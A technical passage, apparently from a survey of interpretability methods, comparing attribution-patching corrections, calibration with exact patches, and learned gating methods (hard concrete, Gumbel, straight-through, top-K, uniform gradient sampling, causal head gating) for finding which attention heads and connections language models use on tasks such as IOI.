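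$$|\text{error}| \;\le\; K\cdot\frac{L_3\,\lVert d_h\rVert^3}{6K^3} \;=\; \frac{L_3\,\lVert d_h\rVert^3}{6K^2}.$$

Doubling the number of steps cuts the bound on the worst-case error to a quarter, but the bound depends on $L_3$, which is unknown in practice. With $L_3$ estimated from three points on each line, the paper's one-step bound held for 82% of head–prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B.

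A one-step estimate can fail when a head's attention is saturated. The slope and its rate of change are both tiny there, so neither indicates the steep region further along.

| Method | Estimated fall in logit difference | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 0.013 | 1 |
| One gradient with curvature correction | 0.080 | 2 |
| Curvature correction in five steps | 3.80 | 10 |
| Average of five gradients at midpoints | 3.57 | 5 |
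| Real patch | 3.52 | 0 (one forward pass) |

The paper also uses the correction to judge whether an estimate is trustworthy. Its reliability score is the size of the correction relative to the estimate $\hat\Delta_h = d_h\cdot g_h$:

$$\tilde R_h = \frac{|d_h^\top H_h\, d_h|}{2\,|\hat\Delta_h|}.$$

A score near 0 suggests that the estimate is accurate, while a score near 1 means that the correction is as large as the estimate. In GPT-2 small, the twelfth head in the fifth layer detects repeated names in the IOI task. Its exact effect was 0.765, the seventh largest, but its gradient estimate was only 0.174, which ranked it 27th. Its score was 1.32, a clear sign that the estimate was unreliable. The correction moved the head up to 12th and raised the estimate to 0.404, which was still only about half of the exact effect.

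The score is less precise when used to detect inaccurate estimates in general. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than 50%, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

The paper recommends estimating every head, flagging those with high scores and correcting only the flagged ones. It reports that this captures 97% of the improvement for 28% of the computation on IOI in GPT-2. But the numerator of the score is the correction itself, up to a factor of a half. Once the score is calculated, applying the correction takes one addition, so skipping it for some heads saves almost no computation. The score is more useful for deciding which heads to actually patch.

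### How much the correction helps

The paper tested these methods on 14 combinations of model and task. It measured each head's effect on the log-probability of the correct token, then averaged the absolute error over the five heads with the largest exact effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of exact effects. "Path integration" here means computing ten gradients separately for each head.

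| Model and task | Plain gradient | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Path integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, comparing years | 19.51% | 7.75% | 6.51% | not run |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual recall | 41.57% | 35.79% | 32.06% | 31.95% |
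| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | not run |

On IOI in Llama-3.1-8B, five steps removed 82% of the error. On factual recall in the same model, they removed 8%. In Pythia-410M on IOI, a single step more than doubled the error, because the patch moved the activations too far for the curvature at the start to be a good guide. (GIM, which aims at joint effects, was less accurate than the plain gradient on all three Llama tasks.)

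According to the paper's text, the one-step correction reduces this error by 72–90% for attention heads, but the reductions in the table are 57% for Llama on IOI, 34% for GPT-2 and 5% for Llama on factual recall. The 72–90% range matches a different measure in the appendix, the typical reduction over all heads, most of which are not among the five that matter most.

The errors on factual recall are also difficult to explain. Path integration for one head should converge to that head's exact effect, and the paper treats it as exact in principle, but it left errors of 32% to 64%. The five-step correction's errors were within half a percentage point of these on all three factual tasks where both methods ran. Two such different approximations would be unlikely to agree so closely if the errors came from using too few points. More likely, both converged on a quantity that differs from the measured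 effect, perhaps because the calculation and the real patch made slightly different interventions. Using more points also did not reduce the error on IOI in Pythia-410M, where it was 17.26% with ten points and 18.47% with 35. The paper does not explain the gap between the estimates and the measured effects, so the factual results are weak evidence about how much of the error comes from curvature.

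### What the same compute buys in real patches

Patching a head takes one forward pass and leaves no error. By the paper's count, the one-step correction takes two backward passes per head, or about as much arithmetic as four forward passes. Even if all the heads share the first backward pass, the second alone takes more computation than patching. The five-step version takes ten backward passes, or about as much arithmetic as 20 forward passes.

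The paper justifies the correction by comparing it with other approximations. At 8 billion parameters and above, the one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task, and the paper calls it the only second-order correction that fits a typical research budget. It says exact patching becomes prohibitive because the compute it needs grows with the number of components, but the correction has the same problem if it treats heads one at a time. The error table also required exact effects for every head, so exact patching was clearly feasible for these models.

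An appendix suggests a way out: calculate one Hessian-vector product for all heads at once and read off each head's share. In terms of gates, the correction for head $h$ needs the second derivative $G_{hh} = \partial^2 M/\partial m_h^2$. A product in the direction of all the heads together gives

$$\sum_j G_{hj} = G_{hh} + \sum_{j\neq h} G_{hj},$$

which also includes the head's interactions with every other head. These are not small. A follow-up by two of the same researchers and a third, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, compared the two parts in Qwen3-8B on IOI. For the median head among 1,152, the interaction terms had a combined size (the square root of their summed squares) 77 times that of the head's own curvature.

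The follow-up also compared how long corrections and real patches take. The table shows results for the 14,336 neurons in an MLP layer of Gemma-2-9B, averaged over three layers and 30 IOI prompts. The error is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects. The selective methods treated the roughly 256 neurons with the largest estimates and left the rest uncorrected.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
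|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient for all neurons | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Real patches of selected neurons | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| One-step correction of selected neurons | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| Five-step correction of selected neurons | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Path integration, eight points, selected neurons | 1.313% | 147.10 |
| Real patches of all neurons | 0% | 125.24 |

The one-step correction took seven times as long as real patches and was less accurate. Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than patching all 14,336. On attention heads in Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 real patches. Part of that gap arose because the patches ran in batches of 16 and the products ran one at a time, but batching can't make a second-order pass faster than a forward pass.

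Computing curvature can still be worthwhile when one product serves many heads. A product in the direction of head $h$ alone also gives $G_{hj}$ for every other head $j$, and $-G_{hj}$ is a second-order estimate of the interaction between the two heads. This estimate is exact in both toy models. Measuring the same interactions by ablation would take a separate run for every pair. *When Attribution Patching Lies* does not measure these terms, so their accuracy in real models is unknown.

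Another option is to give each head a random sign, $z_h = \pm 1$, and calculate one product for the whole vector of signs. Multiplying the result for head $h$ by its own sign gives

$$z_h (Gz)_h = G_{hh} + \sum_{j\neq h} G_{hj}\, z_h z_j .$$

The interactions have random signs, so they average out over many draws and leave each head's curvature. Zhang and colleagues call their version ProbeCal and use it to learn about errors across many prompts, which spreads the computation for the products over those prompts.

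### Using a few exact measurements to correct the rest

Guided-AP, the main method in the follow-up, runs a fixed number of real patches instead of using curvature. Each patch gives a component's exact effect and the error of its gradient estimate. If other components have similar errors, that information improves their estimates too.

For a single prompt and a budget of 256 patches, it works as follows:

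1. Estimate every component's effect with one backward pass.
2. Sort the components by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups and draw eight at random from each.
3. Patch these 64 components and take the median of their errors (exact effect minus estimate).
4. Patch the 192 other components with the largest estimates.
5. Use the exact effects of all 256, and add the median error to every remaining estimate.

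Suppose five of the sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40. Their mean is 0.096, which would overcorrect a typical component, while the median of 0.02 does not reflect the outlier.

The sample has to represent the components that will not be patched. Zhang and colleagues also tried taking the median error from the components with the largest estimates, which would have made a separate sample unnecessary, but this increased the overall error in eight of nine settings. The shared correction also fails if the errors have no common sign. The median is then close to zero, and the 64 patches would have been more useful on the components with large estimates.

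Given the same running time, Guided-AP had a lower average error than patching only the components with the largest estimates. On MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, its error was 17% lower on IOI, 20% lower on subject–verb agreement and 26% lower on factual recall. In Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, it was 11% to 24% lower. Guided-AP took 2.08 seconds per layer to bring the error on IOI in Gemma below 1%, while patching the largest estimates took 16.37 seconds. On subject–verb agreement, however, patching the largest estimates reached that target sooner, and on factual recall Guided-AP did not reach it within its fixed budget.

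These gains may matter little to someone looking for the most important components. Both methods found nearly all of the ten largest effects, and the plain gradient's total error was already below 2%. In addition, the single-prompt tests used neurons, not attention heads. A budget of 256 is under 2% of the neurons in one Gemma layer but a quarter of all the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, where patching every head is a realistic alternative.

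### Learning a head's usual error

Zhang and colleagues tested the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B and the 784 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct over many prompts. In this version, Guided-AP makes 1,600 patches across 50 sets of calibration prompts. It then adds each head's average error to its average gradient estimate on new prompts, without further patching. On factual recall, this cut the error in the heads' average effects by 75% in Qwen3 and 79% in Qwen2.5 compared with uncorrected estimates, although only 13% and 18% of the heads had any calibration measurements. Using the same 1,600 measurements directly as average effects gave 6 to 15 times as much error.

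The correction helps only if it has the same sign as the head's true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05 in the other direction, but a correction of 0.25 leaves 0.15. On IOI in Qwen2.5, Guided-AP raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect the calibration data, because they measured heads on prompts where the estimates were large, and the errors on those prompts may not be typical. On subject–verb agreement, neither model showed a clear gain.

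Researchers can also use calibration measurements to choose which heads to patch on each new prompt. Only the size of a head's error matters for this choice, because a real patch removes the error whether it is positive or negative. Results were mixed even when Zhang and colleagues spread the extra compute over a projected 10,000 prompts. On IOI with 16 patches per prompt, Guided-AP had 12% less error than patching the heads with the largest estimates in Qwen3, but 29% more in Qwen2.5. On factual recall with 128 patches per prompt, ProbeCal had 31% less error in Qwen3 and 35% less in Qwen2.5.

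All of these methods require calibration, and their benefits have to make up for the compute it uses. Where correcting average effects helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it makes up for this compute after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For an analysis of 100 prompts, patching the heads with the largest estimates was more accurate for the same total compute in every setting.

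## How can gradient descent learn which heads to keep?

The estimates so far start from the intact model, and most concern one head at a time. A learned mask adjusts the gates of all the heads together over thousands of small steps. The gradient at each step reflects how much earlier steps have already weakened other heads, so the method searches for a set of heads that works on its own. Interpretability researchers usually keep the model's weights fixed and train only the gates.

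### Two ways to relax an on-off choice

Each *deterministic* gate $m_h$ can take any value from 0 to 1. The model runs with blended head outputs, and the search minimises $L(m) + \lambda\sum_h m_h$.

*Probabilistic* gates are the random subsets from the earlier discussion of noisy gradients, where each head is independently on with probability $\theta_h$. With a penalty on the expected number of heads, the search minimises

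$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{m\sim\theta}[L(m)] + \lambda\sum_h \theta_h .$$

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, used this objective to prune neurons from image classifiers.

The probabilistic version has a property that the deterministic one lacks. Fix every probability except $\theta_k$. Let $A_k$ be the average loss when head $k$ is on and $B_k$ the average loss when it is off. Neither depends on $\theta_k$, so

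$$F(\theta) = \theta_k A_k + (1-\theta_k)B_k + \lambda\theta_k + \text{constant}.$$

This is a straight line in $\theta_k$, so it is lowest at 0 or 1 (or equally low everywhere). From any starting setting, moving each probability in turn to its better end therefore never raises the objective, and after $n$ moves every probability is 0 or 1. So at least one of the best settings is all 0s and 1s, and it also solves the original subset problem.

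Deterministic gates do not have this guarantee. Suppose a model has one head, with $L(m) = (1-m)^2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. The objective is 1 with the head off and 0.5 with it on, but it reaches its minimum of 0.4375 at $m = 0.75$, which leaves the head at three-quarters strength. With a probabilistic gate, the objective is $(1-\theta) + 0.5\,\theta = 1 - 0.5\,\theta$, which is lowest at $\theta = 1$, so the head is kept.

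### Two redundant heads with a penalty

Even when an on-off setting is best, gradient descent may not reach it. Take the redundant pair from the earlier toy models and charge $\lambda$ for each head. The search now maximises

$$J = 1-(1-m_1)(1-m_2) - \lambda(m_1+m_2).$$

Because the output is linear in each gate, replacing the gates with probabilities gives the same formula, so the example covers both relaxations.

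The slope with respect to $m_1$ is $1 - m_2 - \lambda$, and the slope with respect to $m_2$ is $1 - m_1 - \lambda$. If both gates start at the same value, their slopes are equal and they move together. They stop where the slope is zero, at $m_1 = m_2 = 1-\lambda$. The objective there is $(1-\lambda)^2$, but keeping one head scores $1-\lambda$, which is higher. With $\lambda = 0.3$:

| Gates | Objective |
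|---|---|
| Both heads on | 0.40 |
| Both gates at 0.7, where ascent stops | 0.49 |
| One head on | 0.70 |
| Neither head on | 0 |

The stopping point is a saddle. It is the highest point on the line where the gates are equal, but the objective rises as soon as they differ. If $m_1$ is slightly larger, the slope for $m_2$ is slightly lower, so the gap widens. With gates of 0.71 and 0.69 and a step size of 0.1, the gap grows by 10% per step, and after about 50 steps the first head is fully on and the second fully off. If the second gate had been slightly larger instead, the second head would have been kept.

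Which heads the gates keep can depend on the order of the training prompts, random gate values or small differences between the heads, so two runs can return different circuits that work equally well. A gate at zero means that the other heads were enough without that head, but the intact model may still use it.

For cooperating heads, the result depends on the starting gate values instead. With a penalty of 0.7 per head, the slope for each gate is the other gate's value minus 0.7. If the two gates start equal, they rise to 1 from above 0.7 and fall to 0 from below it. Removing both heads is better, but gradient descent keeps them if it starts near the intact model.

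### Sigmoid gates with a size penalty

The simplest estimator gives each head an adjustable number $w_h$ and computes a deterministic gate from it, $m_h = \sigma(w_h)$, where the sigmoid function $\sigma(w) = 1/(1+e^{-w})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A training step runs the model with these gates, adds the penalty $\lambda\sum_h m_h$ and changes each $w_h$ in proportion to

$$\sigma(w_h)\,\big(1-\sigma(w_h)\big)\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_h} + \lambda\right).$$

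One backward pass gives the slopes for all heads. Each slope is multiplied by g(1 − g), where g is the gate's value. This factor is 0.25 for a gate at 0.5 but only 0.0099 for a gate at 0.99, so a gate near 0 or 1 changes slowly.

Since the gates are never negative, the penalty is the sum of their absolute values, known as an L1 penalty. It charges twice as much for a gate at 0.8 as for one at 0.4, so it rewards shrinking a gate as well as closing it. That is why the single head above settled at 0.75. Li and Janson expect this approach to get stuck, with each gate converging to its best strength instead of to 0 or 1. (Causal head gating, which the next section covers, nevertheless learns deterministic gates for heads.)

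### Gumbel-sigmoid gates

Probabilistic gates avoid the shrinkage but need a different way of obtaining gradients, because a random on-off draw has no slope, and the score-function estimator is too noisy. The usual solution separates the randomness from the quantity being learned. For each head with an adjustable number $l$:

1. Draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and compute the noise $\varepsilon = \log u - \log(1-u)$.
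2. Switch the head on if $l + \varepsilon > 0$. This happens with probability $\sigma(l)$, so it is an ordinary on-off draw.
3. Replace that sharp test with a smooth one, $s = \sigma\big((l+\varepsilon)/\tau\big)$.

The random draw no longer depends on $l$, so we can apply the chain rule through $s$ to $l$. The name comes from an equivalent method in which $\varepsilon$ is the difference between two draws of Gumbel noise, each computed as $-\log(-\log U)$.

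A lower temperature $\tau$ pushes the gates closer to 0 and 1. With $l = 0$ and $u = 0.7$, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 moves the gate from 0.70 to 0.9998, but reduces its slope with respect to $l$ from 0.21 to 0.002. At low temperatures, most draws give almost no gradient, and the few that put the gate near 0.5 give a large one.

DiscoGP uses these gates on individual weights and on the connections between components. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) applied it to speech models in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*. The training objective is for the circuit to be small and reproduce the model's answers, and for everything outside it to do no better than guessing. On a 15-vowel classification task, a circuit with 3.1% of the weights of Wav2Vec 2.0 reached 85.6% accuracy, compared with 55.3% for the full encoder with a trained classifier.

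A circuit that beats the full model by 30 points is a success, but also a reason for caution. Wei and colleagues also learned masks for an encoder and classifier with random weights, and these reached 74.3%. Choosing which weights to keep is evidently a form of training, and can create a skill the network never had. Circuits from the trained encoder did better, which shows that they used something it had learned. A mask with one gate per head involves far fewer choices than a mask over weights, so there is less room to create a new solution, but the same kind of risk remains.

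### Hard concrete gates

A Gumbel-sigmoid gate never reaches 0, so a supposedly closed head always contributes a little. Louizos and colleagues removed this leak with the *hard concrete* distribution, which has four steps:

1. Draw $s$ as above, writing $\log\alpha$ for the adjustable number and $\beta$ for the temperature. Its distribution is called the binary concrete.
2. Stretch it to run from slightly below 0 to slightly above 1: $\bar s = s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma$, with $\gamma = -0.1$ and $\zeta = 1.1$.
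3. Clip it: $z = \min(1, \max(0, \bar s))$.
4. Use $z$ as the gate.

Before stretching, $s$ has the density

$$q(s) = \frac{\beta\alpha\, s^{-\beta-1}(1-s)^{-\beta-1}}{\big(\alpha s^{-\beta} + (1-s)^{-\beta}\big)^2},$$

which, for $\beta$ below 1, piles up near 0 and 1. Clipping turns everything below 0 into an exact 0 and everything above 1 into an exact 1. For example, with $\log\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 2/3$, a draw of $u = 0.05$ gives $s = 0.012$, which stretches to $-0.086$ and becomes 0. A draw of $u = 0.3$ gives $s = 0.219$ and a gate of 0.163.

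The chance of an exact 0 has a simple formula. The gate is 0 whenever $s$ is below $0.1/1.2 = 1/12$. Integrating the density gives $P(s<x) = \sigma\big(\beta\log\tfrac{x}{1-x} - \log\alpha\big)$, so

$$P(z=0) = \sigma\big(\tfrac23\log\tfrac1{11} - \log\alpha\big) = \sigma(-1.60 - \log\alpha).$$

| $\log\alpha$ | Exactly 0 | Between 0 and 1 | Exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 80.2% | 18.8% | 1.0% |
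| 0 | 16.8% | 66.4% | 16.8% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 18.8% | 80.2% |

The penalty is the expected number of gates that are not 0:

$$\lambda\sum_h P(z_h \neq 0) = \lambda\sum_h \sigma(\log\alpha_h + 1.60).$$

The L0 penalty counts nonzero gates regardless of their values, and the formula makes it differentiable. A gate at 0.2 counts as much as a gate at 1, so partly closing a gate does not reduce the penalty. However, no gradient from the loss passes through a clipped gate. At $\log\alpha = -3$, the loss affects the gate's parameter in fewer than one draw in five.

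*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) applies hard concrete gates to a language model's whole attention and MLP blocks, single heads and single neurons, all at once. A closed gate replaces a component's activation with the one from a contrasting prompt. After training, the method keeps a component if its gate is more likely than not to be above 0, unless the block that contains it has closed.

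In GPT-2, this left 34 of 144 heads for IOI and 9 for Greater-Than, a task in which the model continues a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" with a later year. The IOI circuit gave the right name 95.8% of the time, but its predictions were further from the full model's (KL divergence 0.466) than those of Edge Pruning (0.169), an earlier method that gates connections. Edge Pruning had kept 82 heads and every MLP neuron, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from removing heads. Haider and colleagues also ran the method on Llama-3.1-8B with a single 40 GB GPU.

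### Straight-through gradients

The *straight-through estimator* keeps the gates at exactly 0 or 1 in the forward pass, so the model never runs with blended outputs. Each head has a score, and the head is on if the score is positive. This step function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the backward pass replaces it with a smooth function, often the identity. Louizos and colleagues point out that the resulting gradients are biased.

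The straight-through gradient is biased because, for a head that is on, it uses the slope at $m_h = 1$, as attribution patching does, except that other heads may already be off. If that slope is a poor guide to the effect of removing the head, so is the straight-through gradient.

In the one-head example with $L(m) = (1-m)^2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the head switches on and off indefinitely. While it is on, the slope of the loss is 0, so the penalty lowers the score by 0.5 times the step size at every step. While it is off, the slope of the loss is $-2$, which outweighs the penalty, and the score rises by 1.5 times the step size at every step. The head is therefore on about three-quarters of the time. Whether the final circuit includes it depends on when training stops, even though keeping it is clearly better.

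Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, used a version whose backward pass substitutes the slope of a sigmoid, which is largest for scores near zero. They gated units smaller than heads, such as neurons and single attention channels, and replaced closed units with their mean activations. For each of 20 simple tasks in Python code, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15. The models they trained with mostly zero weights had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same overall loss.

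### Choosing exactly K heads

In all these methods, $\lambda$ controls the number of heads only indirectly. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, found that this made hard concrete gates difficult to use on BERT. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number of remaining heads from 30 to 11, but other increases left more heads. No value of $\lambda$, however small, kept more than 117 of the 144 heads.

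Their method lets the researcher choose the number, $K$. Each head has an adjustable weight $w_h$. Adding Gumbel noise to the weights and taking the $K$ largest totals gives a random set of exactly $K$ heads, in which heads with larger weights appear more often. To make the choice smooth, the method replaces each selection with a softmax:

1. Compute $r_h = w_h + \text{noise}$ for every head.
2. Apply a softmax to $r_h/\tau$. The result, $g_h$, is a soft choice of the first head.
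3. Add $\log(1-g_h)$ to $r_h$. If the first softmax chose a head almost completely, this pushes its total far down, so the next softmax will choose another.
4. Repeat until there have been $K$ choices, and add them up to get the gates.

Each softmax sums to 1, so the gates sum to $K$. With three heads, $r = (2, 1, 0)$ and $K = 2$, the gates at a temperature of 1 are 1.12, 0.62 and 0.26. The first is above 1 because both softmaxes give much of their weight to the same head. At a temperature of 0.1, the gates are 1.00, 1.00 and 0.00.

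Training starts at a high temperature and gradually lowers it. On BERT with $K = 12$, the chosen heads stopped changing after 14,000 steps. Without the cooling, the search never settled on a set of heads. A fixed $K$ is convenient for making a model smaller, but it is less natural for interpretability, where researchers usually want to find out how many heads a task needs.

### Pruning translation models and BERT

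Learned gates on heads began as a pruning method. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) put hard concrete gates with zero replacement on the 48 encoder heads of an English–Russian translation model. Keeping 10 heads was enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model on news and similar text, and 4 were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU on film subtitles.

With gates on all 144 heads, including those in the decoder, a model that kept 75 heads scored 29.62 BLEU, compared with 29.6 for the full model. A model that kept 26 heads scored 28.90, while a new model trained from the start with the same 26 heads scored 28.41. The encoder heads that survived longest had recognisable roles, such as attending to the next word or linking a verb to its object. The gates ended almost fully open or closed, which Voita and colleagues attribute to the noise.

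The encoder's weights kept training while the gates closed, so these numbers do not show that the original model translated with so few heads. Voita and colleagues saw this continued training move roles between heads. Some heads that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammatical relations.

Li and colleagues measured how much this extra training matters. They pruned heads from a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and from a German–English translation model with 72 heads. In the "frozen" columns, the method chooses heads for a trained model whose weights stay fixed. In the other columns, the weights and gates train together. BERT's scores are percentage accuracy, and the translation scores are BLEU.

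| Model and heads left | Gradient score, frozen | Top-K gates, frozen | Hard concrete, trained | Straight-through, trained | Top-K gates, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 60 | 81.74 | 79.69 | 83.37 | 83.85 | 83.21 |
| BERT, 24 | 47.54 | 70.72 | 81.02 | 81.44 | 81.54 |
| BERT, 12 | 40.59 | 56.29 | 76.91 | 73.79 | 79.74 |
| Translation, 60 | 11.18 | 32.21 | 34.14 | 34.56 | 34.83 |
| Translation, 24 | 0.13 | 20.40 | 33.44 | 33.71 | 33.72 |
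| Translation, 4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 29.09 | 25.45 | 30.33 |

The frozen columns are the relevant ones for interpretability. With 12 heads, BERT's accuracy was 79.74% when the weights could adapt and 56.29% when they were frozen. With 4 heads, the translation model kept most of its quality when the weights could adapt and none when they were frozen.

The frozen columns also compare learned gates with the gradient score of Michel and colleagues, recalculated as heads were removed. On translation, learned gates were far better with 60 or 24 heads left, but neither method worked with 4. On BERT, the gradient score was slightly better with 60 heads left and much worse with 24. This fits the earlier analysis of single-head scores, which identify heads that can be removed while most others remain, but not which few heads can work together.

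All three trained methods scored within one point of each other on BERT with 60 or 24 heads left, and top-K gates pulled ahead only when very few heads remained. Li and colleagues suggest the straight-through estimator when the best performance is not essential, because it is simpler and has fewer settings to tune.

### Uniform gradient sampling

Gradient descent on the probabilities needs, as shown earlier, the average change in loss from switching component $k$ on, over random settings of the others. Li and Janson use the integral from the previous section to write that change as an average of gradients. For any fixed setting of the other gates,

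$$L(m_k=1) - L(m_k=0) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_k}\,dm_k = \mathbb{E}_{U}\left[\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_k}\right|_{m_k=U}\right],$$

where $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1. So it is enough to partly ablate the component by a random amount and take one gradient. A single draw may be far off. In the saturated-attention example, where the exact effect was 3.52, a draw can give anything from 0.013 to 10. But the draws average out to the exact effect, which repeated gradients at the intact model never do.

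This still handles only one component per run. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) partly ablates many components at once and gets all their gradients from the same backward pass. Its only approximation is to use the formula, which assumes that the other components are fully on or off, when some of them are partly ablated.

A component with keep probability $\theta$ is fully on with probability $\theta - w/2$, fully off with probability $1-\theta-w/2$, and gets a random gate between 0 and 1 with probability $w = \theta(1-\theta)$. It is partly ablated in 25% of runs at $\theta = 0.5$ but in under 5% at $\theta = 0.95$, so the interference fades as $\theta$ approaches 0 or 1. The average gate is always $\theta$, so the approximation introduces no error if the loss is linear in each gate, as in the toy models. In a real model, the error depends on how strongly the loss curves as the other gates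 change.

Li and Janson argue that the interference should be small if few components are partly ablated at once. But every probability starts at 0.73, so about a fifth of the components are partly ablated at first, or roughly 6,400 of the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. The assumption is weakest early in training, when the search begins selecting components, so the case for the method depends on its results.

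In the earlier example of 1,024 heads with equal, additive effects, the score-function estimator needed about 100,000 runs to bring its error down to a tenth of the effect. The gradient for each partly ablated head is exactly the effect $a$, so one run is enough.

A training step works as follows:

1. Take 5 prompts and make 12 copies of each, with a different random set of gates for every copy.
2. Close any connection that no longer lies on an open path from the model's input to its output.
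3. Run one forward and one backward pass on all 60 copies.
4. For each connection, average the gradients from the copies in which it was partly ablated, and add the slope of the size penalty.
5. Update the probabilities.

After 10,000 such steps, the circuit consists of the connections with a probability above 0.5.

Li and Janson think this also explains why hard concrete gates work. In their view, the L0 penalty matters less than how often the gates land between 0 and 1, where their gradients roughly approximate the effect of a full ablation. The approximation is rough because hard concrete samples are not uniform and so weight some parts of the path from 0 to 1 more than others.

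### Tests of uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson compared UGS with ACDC, hard concrete gates and attribution patching of connections on the IOI and Greater-Than tasks in GPT-2 small. They used means, resampled activations, counterfactual activations and optimal constants as replacement values. UGS found circuits with a lower loss than the other methods did at any given size, on both tasks and with every replacement value.

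UGS found the IOI circuit of 385 connections mentioned earlier. With counterfactual replacements, that circuit had a KL divergence of 0.220 from the full model. It had 52% fewer connections than the smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable loss, and its loss was 48% lower than that of the best ACDC circuit of similar size.

Hard concrete gates are the closest alternative to UGS, with the same blended runs and the same kind of training. After 10,000 steps, many of their parameters were still near zero, meaning that training had not settled whether to keep those components, while all but a handful of the UGS parameters were strongly positive or negative. To check that a poor implementation of hard concrete gates had not made the comparison unfair, Li and Janson also ran the published code for Edge Pruning, which did no better than their own version.

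Gradient descent can also learn the replacement constants at the same time as the gates. Greedy search cannot easily do this, because the best constants depend on which components are missing, so it would have to learn new ones for every candidate circuit. UGS updates a component's constant only through connections whose gates are exactly 0. Otherwise the constant would adapt to being blended with the real activation and would be wrong once the connection closed. With 1,000 connections on IOI, the loss was 32% lower with optimal constants than with counterfactual replacements.

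Adjustable constants might produce the behaviour by themselves, whatever the circuit. To check this, Li and Janson also trained constants for random IOI circuits of 400 to 500 connections. These circuits had an average loss of 2.723, compared with 4.264 when they used counterfactual replacements instead. The constants helped somewhat, but the loss was still far above the learned circuit's 0.176.

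An independent comparison, *MIB*, was less favourable to UGS. It tested UGS with counterfactual replacements and found that EAP-IG, which needs only a few passes, generally did best. UGS was competitive on CMD, which measures how closely circuits match the full model, but used more memory. It did less well on CPR, which rewards leaving out connections that work against the right answer. *MIB* calls this unsurprising, because UGS trains its circuits to reproduce the model's behaviour, including the parts that hurt performance.

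All of these tests put gates on connections, but the derivation applies unchanged to heads. GPT-2 small would need 144 gates for its heads, instead of 32,491 for its connections.

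## What have learned gates shown about heads in language models?

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) puts a sigmoid gate on every attention head in a large language model, just before the output projection, and trains only the gates. A closed gate replaces the head's result with zero. Training uses the ordinary next-token loss, the negative log-probability of the target text, so the method works on any set of prompts and answers, including long worked solutions. Activation patching also needs contrasting prompts, which are hard to write for a task like mathematics, where no single template covers the problems. Fitting the gates takes minutes, even for models with billions of parameters.

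### Why the gates need two fits

If a head's gate ends training at 0.95, a single fit cannot show whether the task needs that head. The task may need it, so closing the gate would raise the loss. But the head may also have no effect on the task, in which case the gate gets no gradient from the loss and stays near its starting value.

Nam and colleagues therefore add a small push and see which gates resist it:

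1. Fit the gates on the next-token loss alone.
2. Continue from that result with a push towards 1. The final gates are $G^+$.
3. Return to the result of step 1 and continue with a push towards 0. The final gates are $G^-$.

Because $G^+$ and $G^-$ start from the same gates, the differences between them should come from the push. The objective in all three steps is

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h w_h ,$$

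where $w_h$ is the adjustable number behind the gate, so that $G_h = \sigma(w_h)$. The weight $\lambda$ is zero in step 1, positive in step 2 and negative in step 3. The method clips $w_h$ in the second term, so the push stops once a gate is almost fully open or closed.

The gate of a needed head stays open in both fits, the gate of a harmful head stays closed in both, and the gate of an idle head opens or closes depending on which way the fit pushes it.

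| Class | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Predicted effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1-G^+$ | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+ \times (1-G^-)$ | No change |

A head with $G^+ = 0.95$ and $G^- = 0.05$ gets an irrelevance score of 0.90. (The paper's text swaps the two gates in this formula, which would give the same head a score of 0.0025. The version in the paper's table matches the definition.)

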